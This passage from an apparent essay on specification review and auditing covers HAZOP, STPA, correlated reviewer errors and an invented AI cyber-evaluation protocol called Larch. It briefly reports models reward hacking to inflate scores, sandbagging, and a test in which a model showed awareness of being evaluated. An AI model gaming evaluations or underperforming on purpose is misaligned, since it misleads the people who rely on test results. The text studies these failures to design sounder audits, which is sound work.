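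*Audit Cards* includes an item on how the evaluators were selected and paid, which neither of these lists has. But its items are broad, and a general description is enough for a point. Reports averaged 1.15 out of 2 for describing how the evaluators had worked, one of the better results, whereas none of the three reports in the STREAM comparison gave full details of elicitation. The two surveys covered different reports, but the wording of the items probably explains part of the difference.

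Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers, but they designed their software's fields to leave out steps that normally have no published trace, such as pilot runs and commitments made before a test. They argue that forms with many such fields would put people off, and earlier documentation schemes have struggled for that reason. Readers therefore cannot tell from the figures whether testers did this preparatory work. The fields would probably also leave out a check that a machine is offline.

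Longer lists also take more time to fill in, and an evaluator who spends two days on a form may run fewer tests. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time and that evaluators often have little to spare.

Drawing on sources outside the field can make a list less dependent on existing habits. Zhu and colleagues compiled theirs from their own experience, good practice in existing benchmarks, known faults, and established methods in areas such as software testing. They took the item on statistical significance from wider research on evaluation, and cite no existing agentic benchmark as its source. It was one of the items that nine of the ten benchmarks lacked.

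Using several surveys together helps less than it might seem to, because their lists have overlapping origins. Anka Reuel co-wrote both *Audit Cards* and *Evaluation Cards*. Three people wrote the STREAM comparison, and all of them had helped to write STREAM. *Evaluation Cards* also draws its structure partly from earlier frameworks, including a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure. An item that nobody in this group has thought of will be missing from all their lists.

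### Audits of whole systems

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews work on audits that look beyond an AI model to its connections with other components, its users and other systems. The review covers 58 documents selected from 4,259, most of which were found through database searches in November 2024. It compares this work with three conditions for aerospace audits: the auditors are independent outsiders, they follow an established standard, and they test the whole system for faults.

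More than half of the documents named no auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues report that the documents readily met the third condition, but this follows from how they chose the documents, since they had excluded any that covered only the model.

The other two results also need care, because nearly two thirds of the documents propose a way of auditing rather than apply an existing one. A proposal may name no auditor because nobody has used it yet, so the figures describe the literature better than they describe the audits companies have undergone.

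Davis and colleagues found 33 different qualities that the audits would assess. Technical performance was the most common, appearing in 69% of the documents. Completeness, the quality most relevant to missing steps, appeared in five documents (8.6%). They use the word both for whether a process has all the parts it needs and for whether an audit covers the range of conditions in which people will use the system. These are close to the questions in a specification review.

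None of the five assessed completeness where one AI system feeds into another. Davis and colleagues think this is probably due to limited access. The necessary information is often spread across several organisations, as it was in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, but only about a quarter of the 58 documents gave outside suppliers any direct part in the audit.

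## Specification review and independent checking

A reviewer who starts by reading the eleven-step isolation sheet will probably judge whether those steps make sense, and may never ask whether there should be a twelfth. It helps to start from the result instead. Before anyone touches the conductors, the line must be dead and the crew must know that it is. The reviewer writes down what could make either condition false and what the crew would have to do about it. Asking how the crew would know the line is dead leads to a voltage test, without the reviewer having read any procedure. The reviewer opens the sheet only after finishing this list, and then compares the two.

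This is enough for a short job that the reviewer understands. For longer jobs, engineers use more formal methods, which vary in how much they depend on the written text.

### Guide words for every step

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a series of meetings in which a team applies a fixed list of guide words to a design or a procedure. The British chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s, originally for procedures, although most teams now use it to examine equipment in normal running. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, explain how to apply it to a written procedure:

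1. State what the procedure assumes about the plant before step 1.
2. Split each written step into single actions.
3. Apply each guide word to each action.
4. For every deviation that could do harm, record the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards.
5. Recommend a change where the safeguards are too weak.

For the isolation sheet, with the steps numbered as in the full procedure, some of the entries might be:

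| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The procedure needs a step before this one but does not include it | Before step 10, nobody has established that the line is dead |
| Skip (not done) | The crew does not perform the step | Step 4: a supply still feeds the line |
| Part of | The crew performs only some of it | Step 4: the crew opens one disconnector out of two |
| Less | The crew does too little, or acts too slowly | Step 5: some stored charge remains |
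| Out of sequence | The crew performs the step too early | Step 10: the crew earths the line before disconnecting it |
| Other than | The crew acts on the wrong thing | Step 4: the crew disconnects a neighbouring line |

"Missing" is the only guide word that prompts a team to look directly for a specification gap. Practitioners added it in the early 1990s, and Bridges and Clark still list it as optional. They think the purpose of a HAZOP is to find out what happens when people fail to follow a procedure, not to make sure the procedure is accurate. A team can therefore complete a HAZOP without asking whether a step is missing.

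Other guide words can lead the team to the gap indirectly. If the team applies "skip" to step 4, it finds that the crew would earth a live conductor. The team then looks for a safeguard that would stop the crew in time, and the eleven-step sheet has none. With the full procedure, the team would have listed step 9, the voltage test, as that safeguard.

Bridges and Clark advise teams not to apply guide words to steps that begin with "check" or "verify", because these steps will come up anyway as safeguards against other errors. This saves time, and a missing check still shows up as an empty cell. But a team that follows the advice will not ask what happens if the crew does the voltage test with a broken tester.

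A safeguard can also make a gap look harmless. In one of Bridges and Clark's worked examples, a refinery unit has lost its cooling water and operators must shut off the feed to two reactors at the control valves. The team noticed that the procedure did not tell operators to check that the bypass valve was also closed. An open bypass would keep feeding the reactor and could cause a runaway reaction. The team listed the operators' training, which requires them always to check bypasses, as one of the safeguards. The team may have been right that training and alarms were enough, but its worksheet does not recommend adding the check to the procedure, so the gap remained.

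The method takes a lot of time. After an accident destroyed the Phillips polyethylene plants in Pasadena, Texas, a team studied about 700 steps of the new start-up, shutdown and maintenance procedures. The meetings took about 100 hours over two and a half weeks, or nearly nine minutes per step.

### Starting from the harm

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) does not need a written procedure. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four stages. First, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, the analyst draws a diagram showing who or what controls the process, through which actions, and what information comes back. Third, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe, and finally why that might happen.

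A control action can be unsafe because the controller does not give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. In the isolation job, the electrician is the controller and the supply line is the process:

| Control action | Not giving it | Giving it | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopping it too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
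| Disconnect every supply | The line stays live | No danger to the crew | Work has already begun | Covered by the locks |
| Lock the disconnectors | Someone can switch the line back on | No danger to the crew | Someone switches on before the lock is in place | A lock comes off while a colleague is still working |
| Earth the conductors | The line could become live during the work | A short circuit, if the line is live | A short circuit, if earthing comes before disconnection | The earths come off while a colleague is still working |

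The analyst must state the circumstances that make each action unsafe. Earthing a line is dangerous if the line is live, so the electrician needs a way to tell whether it is live.

Leveson and Thomas derive feedback needs from each controller's responsibilities. In their aircraft example, a control unit must release and reapply the brakes during a skid, so it needs a signal such as wheel speed to detect skidding. By the same reasoning, an electrician who must earth only dead lines needs a voltage reading from the place of work. The eleven-step sheet provides only a drawing, a label and the positions of the known disconnectors, so the analyst can find the missing step by noticing that there is no voltage reading. In the last stage, the analyst asks how feedback could be wrong, which leads to the instruction to test the voltage tester.

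The analysis found both gaps without using the sheet, but it can miss other hazards. The *STPA Handbook* warns that a control diagram does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close components are or how fire spreads. An analyst who relied on the diagram could easily miss the live parts beside the line, or the gas in the pit at the second plant. The list of hazards in the first stage has to cover such physical dangers.

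STPA is also useful after a design is finished. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) makes this point about systems already in use.

### Going to where the job happens

In a walk-through, the reviewer and someone who does the job take the procedure to where it is used and go through it step by step, pointing to each valve, label or switch without operating anything. Bridges and Clark recommend this as preparation for a HAZOP, but they call it optional because somebody should have done it when validating the procedure. That assumption is risky, because inspectors found poor validation at many US nuclear plants.

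On a walk-through of the plant with the gas-filled pit, the reviewer would have to stand at the edge of the pit and might well ask about the air. At the first plant, the reviewer might see two cables entering a cabinet where the drawing shows only one, but would not see a cable that runs under the floor.

The Health and Safety Executive recommends always involving the people who use procedures in writing them, to encourage ownership and compliance. These people also know which steps they add from habit, so a reviewer should ask them at each point, "What do you do here that isn't on the sheet?" Bridges and Clark recommend including both a senior and a junior operator in a HAZOP. This could help reveal missing steps, because the senior operator knows the unwritten checks and the junior one may have to ask why they are necessary.

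An auditor who finds a gap in this way may have no requirement to cite against it. Guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lets the auditor record an "observation", meaning that the site meets the requirements but could still improve, instead of a "finding", which reports a failure to meet a requirement.

### How well the methods work

The published numbers on HAZOP of procedures are mostly practitioners' estimates. Some teams try to cover non-routine work by adding a general prompt such as "deviations during maintenance" to a study of the equipment. Bridges and Clark estimate that this may find 10% of the accident scenarios in such work, and that plants that never analyse procedures for non-routine work miss 60 to 80% of the scenarios. Both figures come from consultants who recommend the fuller method, not from a trial in which teams examined the same plant in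 different ways.

After the HAZOP at the Phillips plant, specialists separately calculated how likely human error was in the task that had led to the accident, and they made no new recommendations. This is mildly reassuring, but the calculation covered only one task, and a step that the HAZOP team had overlooked could have been missing from it too.

Leveson and Thomas argue that analysing a system part by part cannot identify human error or mistakes in requirements, and they group HAZOP with the traditional methods based on chains of failures. In the refinery example, however, a HAZOP team did find an unwritten precaution, which is evidence against a strong version of this claim. Teams using STPA may still find more such gaps than teams using HAZOP. Researchers could test this by giving comparable teams the same faulty procedure, randomly assigning each team a method, and counting the gaps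 found, much as the inspection trials in Rio did for security checklists.

Most process-safety hazard studies concentrate on normal running, but Bridges and Clark found that 66% of the 47 major accidents they compiled happened during start-up, maintenance or other non-routine work. Continuous plants typically spend 5% of the year or less in such states, so an hour of non-routine work would be about 37 times as likely to produce a major accident as an hour of normal running. The exact ratio depends on which accidents Bridges and Clark chose.

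Bridges and Clark give the example of BP's refinery in Texas City, where a column overfilled during start-up in 2005 and an explosion followed. The earlier HAZOP had covered continuous running. Its team decided that a high-level switch in the column was not critical because they expected operators to notice a high level on their rounds and instruments elsewhere to show a problem. During start-up, however, operators routinely filled the column above the switch. Bridges and Clark think a study of start-up would probably have revealed how much depended on the switch. They made that judgement after the accident, but the HAZOP's scope is documented.

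AIChE lists other common failures. Teams dismiss a serious scenario as "double jeopardy" because it requires two independent failures at once. They also conduct reviews without operators, or without the records of changes to the plant. At the isolation plant, only such a record might have mentioned the contractor's second feed. AIChE recommends assuming that the bad outcome has happened and asking what would detect or limit it. A team that did this could ask how the crew would discover that the line was live without first knowing how it became live.

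### Why two reviewers miss the same gaps

A plant can also add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 30% of the gaps and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But some gaps are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each gap in the easier half and a 50% chance of missing each gap in the harder half. Each reviewer still misses 30% on average, but together they miss (0.1² + 0.5²) ÷ 2, or 13%.

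The reviewers in this example have not talked to each other or copied anything. If we already know how hard a gap is to spot, learning that one reviewer missed it doesn't change the chance that the other did. But when we don't know, one reviewer's miss makes it more likely that the gap is a hard one, so the chance that the other reviewer also missed it rises from 30% to 43%.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result for computer programs that fail on the same input. In terms of reviewers, let p be the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a given gap. Then, averaged over all gaps:

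chance that both miss = average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

In the example, the variance is 0.04, which accounts for the difference between 9% and 13%. A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if every gap is equally hard to see. The misses of similar reviewers are therefore almost never independent, even when the reviewers work independently.

The error grows with the number of reviewers:

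| Reviewers | Gaps all of them miss, if every gap is equally hard | Gaps all of them miss, if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.6% |

More reviewers still help in both columns, but only with gaps that at least one of them can see. If one gap in ten involves something missing from the plant drawing, and every reviewer relies on that drawing, at least 10% of the gaps will go undetected no matter how many reviewers the plant hires. Like the adviser on the Nimrod, these reviewers may come from different organisations and still depend on the same account of the system.

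*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which the effect is much larger. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.37%, or 110 times as many. Nearly all the failures occur on a few difficult inputs, so adding a second program removes only about a third of the failures.

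They also describe Littlewood and Miller's remedy, which is to have the two parties deliberately work in different ways. Suppose that one reviewer does STPA at a desk and another walks through the job, and that the gaps that are hard for one are easy for the other. Each still misses 30% on average, but the chance that both miss any given gap is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, compared with 9% if their misses were unrelated. Real methods are unlikely to complement each other this neatly, but the calculation is a reason to choose a second reviewer with different knowledge and methods, not just a different employer. Jahanian similarly recommends that, for automatic shutdown systems, the plant's owner and the supplier review each other's requirements.

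### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote among the results. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly.

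Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They each worked alone from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 such inputs would be expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults found involved more than one version.

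One shared fault was an omission. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of geometry, and did not think that any of the shared faults came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. If the specification had lacked a necessary condition, all 27 versions would probably have lacked it too, and a vote would have confirmed the wrong answer.

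Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote the objections and answer them:

- The critics called the programming casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates.
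- The critics saw no proper rules to keep the programmers apart. The reply was that the rules matched UCLA's, that some of the programmers were 3,000 miles apart, and that all the correlated failures involved versions from both universities.
- The critics thought the program too small to allow much diversity. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA's was small too, and that its longer specification had dictated much of the design, which left less room for diversity.
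- The critics had found hardly any identical faults in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson pointed out that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that UCLA had not published a test of whether failures were independent.

The reply is convincing on independence. A NASA experiment with 20 versions from four universities also rejected independence, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was in the group that analyzed the results. The objection about size is harder to dismiss because students wrote all of these programs, and the programs were small. Professionals might share fewer mistakes, but the participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose faults coincided with those of a student who had none.

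The experiment is often cited as proof that separate versions are useless, but combining them improved reliability on average. When Knight and Leveson calculated the results of majority votes among three versions, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% to 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues note, however, that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Similarly, an average gain from hiring two reviewers does not guarantee that a particular pair will do well.

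The question is topical again because language models can now write many versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Versions from one model may well share more mistakes than those written by students at two universities.

### Estimating how many gaps remain

Two reviewers' lists can provide a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose that one reviewer finds 12 gaps, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests a detection rate of one half. If so, the second reviewer's 10 gaps are about half of all the gaps, and the total is 20:

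estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 of an estimated 20, so about 4 remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from animals they have caught and marked.

With such small numbers, the estimate is very rough. If 5 gaps had been on both lists, the estimate would have been 7 unseen gaps, and with 7 on both lists it would have been about 2. The reviewers must also work separately and hand in their lists before they talk, and somebody has to decide when two differently worded entries describe the same gap. Somebody also has to remove false alarms before calculating the estimate, because a false alarm on only one list makes the estimated total too high.

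Correlated misses cause a larger problem. The next table applies the formula to 100 gaps and two reviewers who each find 70, using the average results for the three cases discussed above:

| How the reviewers' misses are related | On both lists | Found in all | Really unseen | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 49 | 91 | 9 | 9 |
| The same gaps are hard for both | 53 | 87 | 13 | 5 |
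| Gaps that are hard for one are easy for the other | 45 | 95 | 5 | 14 |

When the same gaps are hard for both reviewers, their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low. Shared sources have this effect because they make the same gaps easy or hard for both reviewers to find. A pair with complementary methods finds more gaps but gets a higher estimate, so a plant that chose the pair with the lowest estimate would choose the wrong one.

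The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. If similar reviewers working from the same documents find mostly different gaps, many gaps probably remain. A large overlap in their findings may mean that they have found nearly everything, or that they have the same blind spots.

Seeded omissions provide a second measure that does not require comparing reviewers. If a reviewer notices eight of ten seeded omissions and also finds 12 real gaps, the detection rate is 80%. The estimated number of real gaps is then 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15, so about three remain unfound. The test organiser must keep the altered copy of the procedure away from the crews.

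Ten seeded omissions are too few for a precise estimate. A reviewer who notices eight could have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%, which would put the number of real gaps between 12 and 27.

Seeding more omissions would narrow this range, but it would not make them resemble the real ones. Removing a step often leaves traces. If the organiser deletes step 6, locking the disconnectors, the next step is still to put the keys in the key safe, and an attentive reader will wonder which keys. A step the author never thought of may leave no such clue. If reviewers notice 80% of the seeded omissions but only 40% of the real ones, the 12 gaps they found are out of a total of 30, and 18 remain instead of three.

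The organiser can make the test harder by removing every reference to a step, or by choosing steps that other plants added after accidents. It also helps if the person who chooses the steps has different training and sources from the reviewers. Even so, the test can only cover steps that somebody has already thought of.

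## How to write and audit an AI evaluation protocol

Suppose that a developer is about to release a language model called Larch and wants to know whether it could break into company networks on its own. Larch is invented, and so is the nine-step protocol that the developer's testing team writes:

1. State the claim: working alone, with hacking tools and $200 of computing per attempt, Larch takes over fewer than 5% of small company networks.
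2. Build 100 practice networks on machines with no internet access.
3. Load Larch with its safeguards switched off.
4. Give Larch the standard prompt, which tells it to find a secret text on the network's main server.
5. Run one attempt on each network.
6. Let the scoring program count a success whenever Larch submits the secret text.
7. Repeat any attempt in which the software crashed.
8. Approve the release if no more than one attempt succeeded.
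9. File the transcripts and the report.

The decision rule in step 8 fits the claim. If one of 100 independent attempts succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at most about 4.7%. With two successes, that upper limit rises to about 6.2%.

But the protocol lacks three steps: testing from inside the practice machines whether they are offline, confirming that the tested version of Larch is the one customers will get, and trying the scoring program on answers already known to be right or wrong.

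Suppose all three omissions matter. The machines have a working internet connection, the team tested an older copy that is worse at hacking, and the scoring program rejects a correct answer if Larch puts quotation marks around it. Larch takes over eight networks, the program counts only one, and the developer approves the release. An auditor who compares the transcripts with the nine steps will find that the team followed all of them.

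### From the claim to the steps

The team could have found two of the missing steps by asking how the claim could be false even if the test came out well. For each answer, the protocol needs a step that would expose the problem. Each step needs an owner, a record and an acceptance condition, which is a result, fixed in advance, that the team must get before it continues.

Knowing which errors are dangerous helps when writing or auditing a protocol. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists five things that can distort a score. Contamination, where the model has seen the answers or can look them up, and reward hacking, where it gets credit through a shortcut, usually make the score too high. Refusals, broken tasks, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) usually make it too low.

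The errors can be large. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks about 13 hours long, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking. An inflated score like this is the first error to look for when the claim is that a model is good at something. Larch's claim is that a model is bad at something, so the team should look first for anything that could make the score too low.

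| How the claim could be false | Step | Acceptance condition | Owner | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer rejects real successes | Run it on known successes and failures | Every mark is right | An engineer who did not write the scorer | The cases and their marks |
| Customers get a different version | Compare the tested files with the release files | They are identical | The release manager | Both fingerprints, with dates |
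| Larch refused to try | Search the transcripts for refusals | No refusals | The test lead | The search and its results |
| Some networks are impossible to take over | Have a person break into each one | The person retrieves every secret text | A security engineer | The commands that worked |
| The prompt or tools hold Larch back | Improve them on separate practice networks | Further changes no longer raise the score | The elicitation lead | Every setting tried |

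The last row needs separate networks because a team that adjusts its prompt on the 100 test networks is partly fitting the prompt to those networks. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result, though the number of items in each set matters more than the percentages.

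The table has no row for the internet connection. An open connection would probably help Larch, so it is unlikely to make this claim look true when it is false. The isolation step supports a second claim, that running the test will not harm anyone outside it. The team never wrote that claim down. If it had, an open connection would have been one of the first possible failures to consider. A team that works out its steps only from the result it wants to report can therefore leave out the step that protects other people.

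Tracing the steps can also show that the claim is too weak for the decision. At a 5% success rate and $200 per attempt, an attacker would pay $4,000 on average to take over a network, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI recommends reporting this expected cost per success where testers can measure it.

The 5% could also mean either that Larch always succeeds on the same five networks or that it has an independent 5% chance on every attempt. Further attempts would gain an attacker nothing in the first case, but in the second, 20 attempts on any given network would have a 64% chance of taking it over. One attempt per network cannot distinguish between these cases. Princeton University researchers point out that a model may fail on the same tasks every time or on different tasks in each run, so they ran each task five times in their own research.

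### Measuring what the protocol assumes

Step 2 describes the machines as having no internet access but includes no measurement to confirm this. To turn the assumption into a precondition, the team can ask what an engineer would observe if the machines did have access.

To check isolation, the engineer works from the same machine and user account that Larch will use, and tries to open a web page by name, reach an outside server by its numerical address, and download a software package. All three attempts should fail. The numerical address matters because a machine that cannot look up names may still have an open route to the internet. The engineer then checks the test itself, as electricians check a voltage tester, by repeating the attempts from a machine known to be online, where they should succeed. Without this check, a broken test script would make every machine look isolated.

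The team should repeat this test before each batch of attempts and after the final batch. If a test fails, every attempt since the last passed test is suspect. The outside server should belong to the team, so that a successful connection does no harm.

The engineer identifies the version by calculating a fingerprint of the model files, a short code that changes with any change to the files. The release manager repeats the calculation on the day of release, because developers may train a model further after testing it. Comparing names or file sizes is not enough. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites records of 298 web pages whose content had changed, 294 of which were still exactly the same length. The fingerprint covers only the model files, so the record also needs to include the settings and safeguards used with the model.

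For the safeguards in step 3, the engineer sends a request that they would normally block. If Larch answers it, they are off.

The scorer needs testing on awkward cases as well as plain ones. It would mark twenty plain answers correctly, but a single answer in quotation marks would reveal the fault. If a language model scores the answers, its errors are less regular, so the number of cases matters more. A model that correctly marks ten out of ten known successes could still be missing up to 26% of successes, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 correct marks out of 59. The International Network recommends comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

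These checks are cheap compared with the test itself, which costs $20,000 in computing for 100 attempts. The team can fix a scoring fault by rescoring the saved transcripts, but if it tested the wrong version, it has to pay for all the attempts again.

### Stop rules and exclusions

A stop rule states in advance what will interrupt the test and who may restart it. Larch's protocol needs at least four:

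- If a practice machine contacts an outside address, the system ends every attempt at once, and only the security lead can restart them.
- If the scorer marks a known case wrongly, the team repairs it and marks all the transcripts again.
- If the fingerprint of the model files changes, the team sets aside every result since the last match.
- If more than five attempts crash, the team finds the cause before repeating any.

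The rule on crashes corrects a weakness in step 7. A successful break-in could crash the practice server, so a team that repeated every crashed attempt until one ran without crashing could discard Larch's successes.

The protocol should also list what the team decided not to test, with the reason and the conclusion that the team therefore cannot draw.

| Exclusion | Reason | What the result cannot show |
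|---|---|---|
| Attempts costing more than $200 | Limited budget | That Larch would fail with more computing |
| Attacks by people using Larch as an assistant | They need a separate study with volunteers | That Larch is of no use to criminals |
| Industrial control systems | The team has no practice system | Anything about power stations |
| Deliberate underperformance | The team has no reliable test for it | That the score is the best Larch can do |

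The first exclusion could matter a lot. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under a particular budget, not as the model's maximum.

The last exclusion reflects a limit of current methods. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by indicating that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that it was being tested. The result is reassuring about that test, but less so about tests that give a model a stronger reason to hide an ability.

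An auditor who notices that the protocol omits industrial systems can see from this list that the team left them out on purpose, and can ask whether the reason is good enough.

### The audit, in order

An audit of the Larch protocol has six stages. As in the review of the isolation sheet, the auditor lists the steps the protocol needs before reading the ones it contains.

**1. List the needed steps.** The auditor receives the claim, the purpose of the test and a description of Larch, but not the protocol. The auditor writes down how the claim could be false and how the test could do harm, then lists the steps that would prevent or reveal each problem. The list includes "isolate the machines" and "check the scorer on known answers". The auditor doesn't think of comparing versions.

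**2. Compare the lists.** The scorer check is on the auditor's list but not in the protocol, so the auditor has found the first gap. "Isolate the machines" seems to match step 2, and the auditor moves on. The protocol also has a rule for crashed attempts, which the auditor had forgotten, so the comparison shows gaps in both lists.

**3. Check each item by name.** The auditor now takes lists written by other people, such as published guidance and incident reports, and looks for each item in the protocol. One item is a check that the tested system is the one in use, which Brundage and colleagues include in their second level of audit. The protocol lacks this check, which is the second gap.

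The wording of these checks affects whether they reveal a missing step. In this example, the auditor asks, "Does the protocol provide for isolation?", gets the answer yes, and misses the third gap. Asking "Which step measures isolation from inside the machine, what result counts as a pass, and where is the record?" would reveal it.

An audit can also turn into box-ticking at this point. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards encourage people to satisfy the measure and neglect its purpose, while loose ones let companies look for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion. Asking for a measurement makes it harder to tick a box falsely, because the person checking has to supply the address they tried and the error message they got.

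**4. Rehearse a run.** The auditor watches the team carry out one complete attempt and asks for access to Larch's machine. The auditor opens a web page from that machine, which should be impossible, and so finds the third gap. The auditor also submits a correct answer in several formats to see how the scorer marks them.

The International Network similarly advises testers to start with small runs and check that the logs are complete and the results plausible before running the full test. If an auditor joins the rehearsal, at least one person there doesn't already believe that the machines are offline.

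**5. Check conformance.** After the team corrects the protocol and runs the test, the auditor compares the run with the written protocol. The auditor first has to identify every attempt the team made. The team's folder contains 100 transcripts, but the billing records for the practice machines show 131 attempts. Of the 31 attempts missing from the folder, the team can explain 22 as tuning and six as crashes. An engineer stopped the other three by hand, which no rule in the protocol allows.

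Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record should state whether the observation was complete, which population it came from, and what people excluded and why. In their example, 82 of the 3,413 web addresses in a register had to be excluded because the software might not have read the whole page. For 74 of those, the reading had stopped at exactly the maximum size the software could read. Nobody had tampered with the records, but they covered only part of the page. A transcript could likewise end at its size limit before Larch finds the secret text.

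**6. Report what nobody examined.** The auditor lists the transcripts left unread, the machines not inspected and the documents the developer withheld, and gives the reason for each. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on, so that a finding lapses, pending review, when there is a new model version or a change to the safeguards.

| Stage | Scorer never checked | Version never compared | Isolation never measured |
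|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's own list, then comparison | Found | Missed, because the auditor forgot it too | Missed, because step 2 seems to cover it |
| Check of each item by name | Already found | Found | Missed, because the question was too loose |
| Rehearsal | Already found | Already found | Found |
| Conformance check on the original nine steps | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |

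Another auditor might find the gaps in a different order, or all three at the start. The stages are useful because each relies on different knowledge: the auditor's own, other people's, and what the machines actually do.

The auditor can write the first list without confidential information and needs only documents for the next two stages. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites METR's review of OpenAI's method for gpt-oss-120b as a case in which outsiders could offer useful recommendations from documents alone. The rehearsal and the conformance check require access to machines and logs. If a developer refuses this access, the auditor can still review the specification, but the report should state that nobody tested whether the written steps worked.

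### A gap that the audit would still miss

Suppose the team responds to the audit by blocking every outside connection and repeating the isolation test. The test now passes, and the auditor closes the finding.

But each attempt starts from a saved copy of the machines, and their clocks can no longer correct themselves by contacting a time server on the internet. Many company networks refuse a login if the clocks of the two computers differ by more than about five minutes. Larch often steals a valid password but fails to log in, and it has no permission to change the clock. Its score falls for a reason unrelated to its ability.

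Neither the auditor's list nor the published lists used in the third stage include clocks. A person did break into every practice network, but before the team blocked the connections. Repeating the rehearsal after the correction might reveal the fault, but only if it included a login with a stolen password.

A separate test is more likely to expose it. If another organisation builds its own practice networks and Larch takes over 12% of them, the two results conflict and somebody has to find out why. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, calls this a robustness assessment, in which outsiders test the same claim with their own methods. It costs more than reviewing the developer's test, and the Forum notes that few people have both the testing skills and the knowledge of the field.

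### What current guidance includes

The Forum distinguishes robustness assessments from confirmation, in which outsiders examine the developer's own test. They can rerun the test, review its method, or follow the reasoning from the results to the decision. The Forum acknowledges that each approach has limits. Rerunning the test can expose mistakes in the original set-up, but takes a lot of time and computing. Reviewing the method cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs, such as the open connection. Reviewing the reasoning relies on documents, which describe how the developer meant a system to work.

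The next table compares three sets of advice on the points that matter in the Larch example.

| | International Network | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Automated tests of what models can do | Outside tests of abilities and safeguards | Outside assessment of dangerous abilities and safeguards |
| Isolation | Turn off internet access where it is not essential, and isolate environments carefully | No specific check | Secure test environments, as an area for further work |
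| Version | Record the version and who provides it | Report the tested system and how closely the test fits the claim | Use a representative version |
| Scoring | Compare automated scores with human judgements | Look for unfair scoring and shortcuts | Review the scoring method |
| Decision rule | Outside its scope | Not on its list for reports | Reviewers may examine thresholds and acceptance criteria |
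| Auditor's own list before reading the protocol | No | No | No |

The scorer check is the best covered of the three missing steps. All three documents include the model version, but a team could record the version number, as the International Network recommends, and still release a different model. None of the documents includes measuring isolation from inside the machine. The International Network discusses internet access mainly as a way for models to cheat, rather than as a danger to other people.

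OpenAI is particularly strong on elicitation. It asks evaluators to test its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, because a model may do much worse with simpler software. This is a sensible minimum, but if an evaluator used only Codex, any fault in it would affect both their results and OpenAI's. OpenAI also doesn't address how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, rather than whether it is able to.

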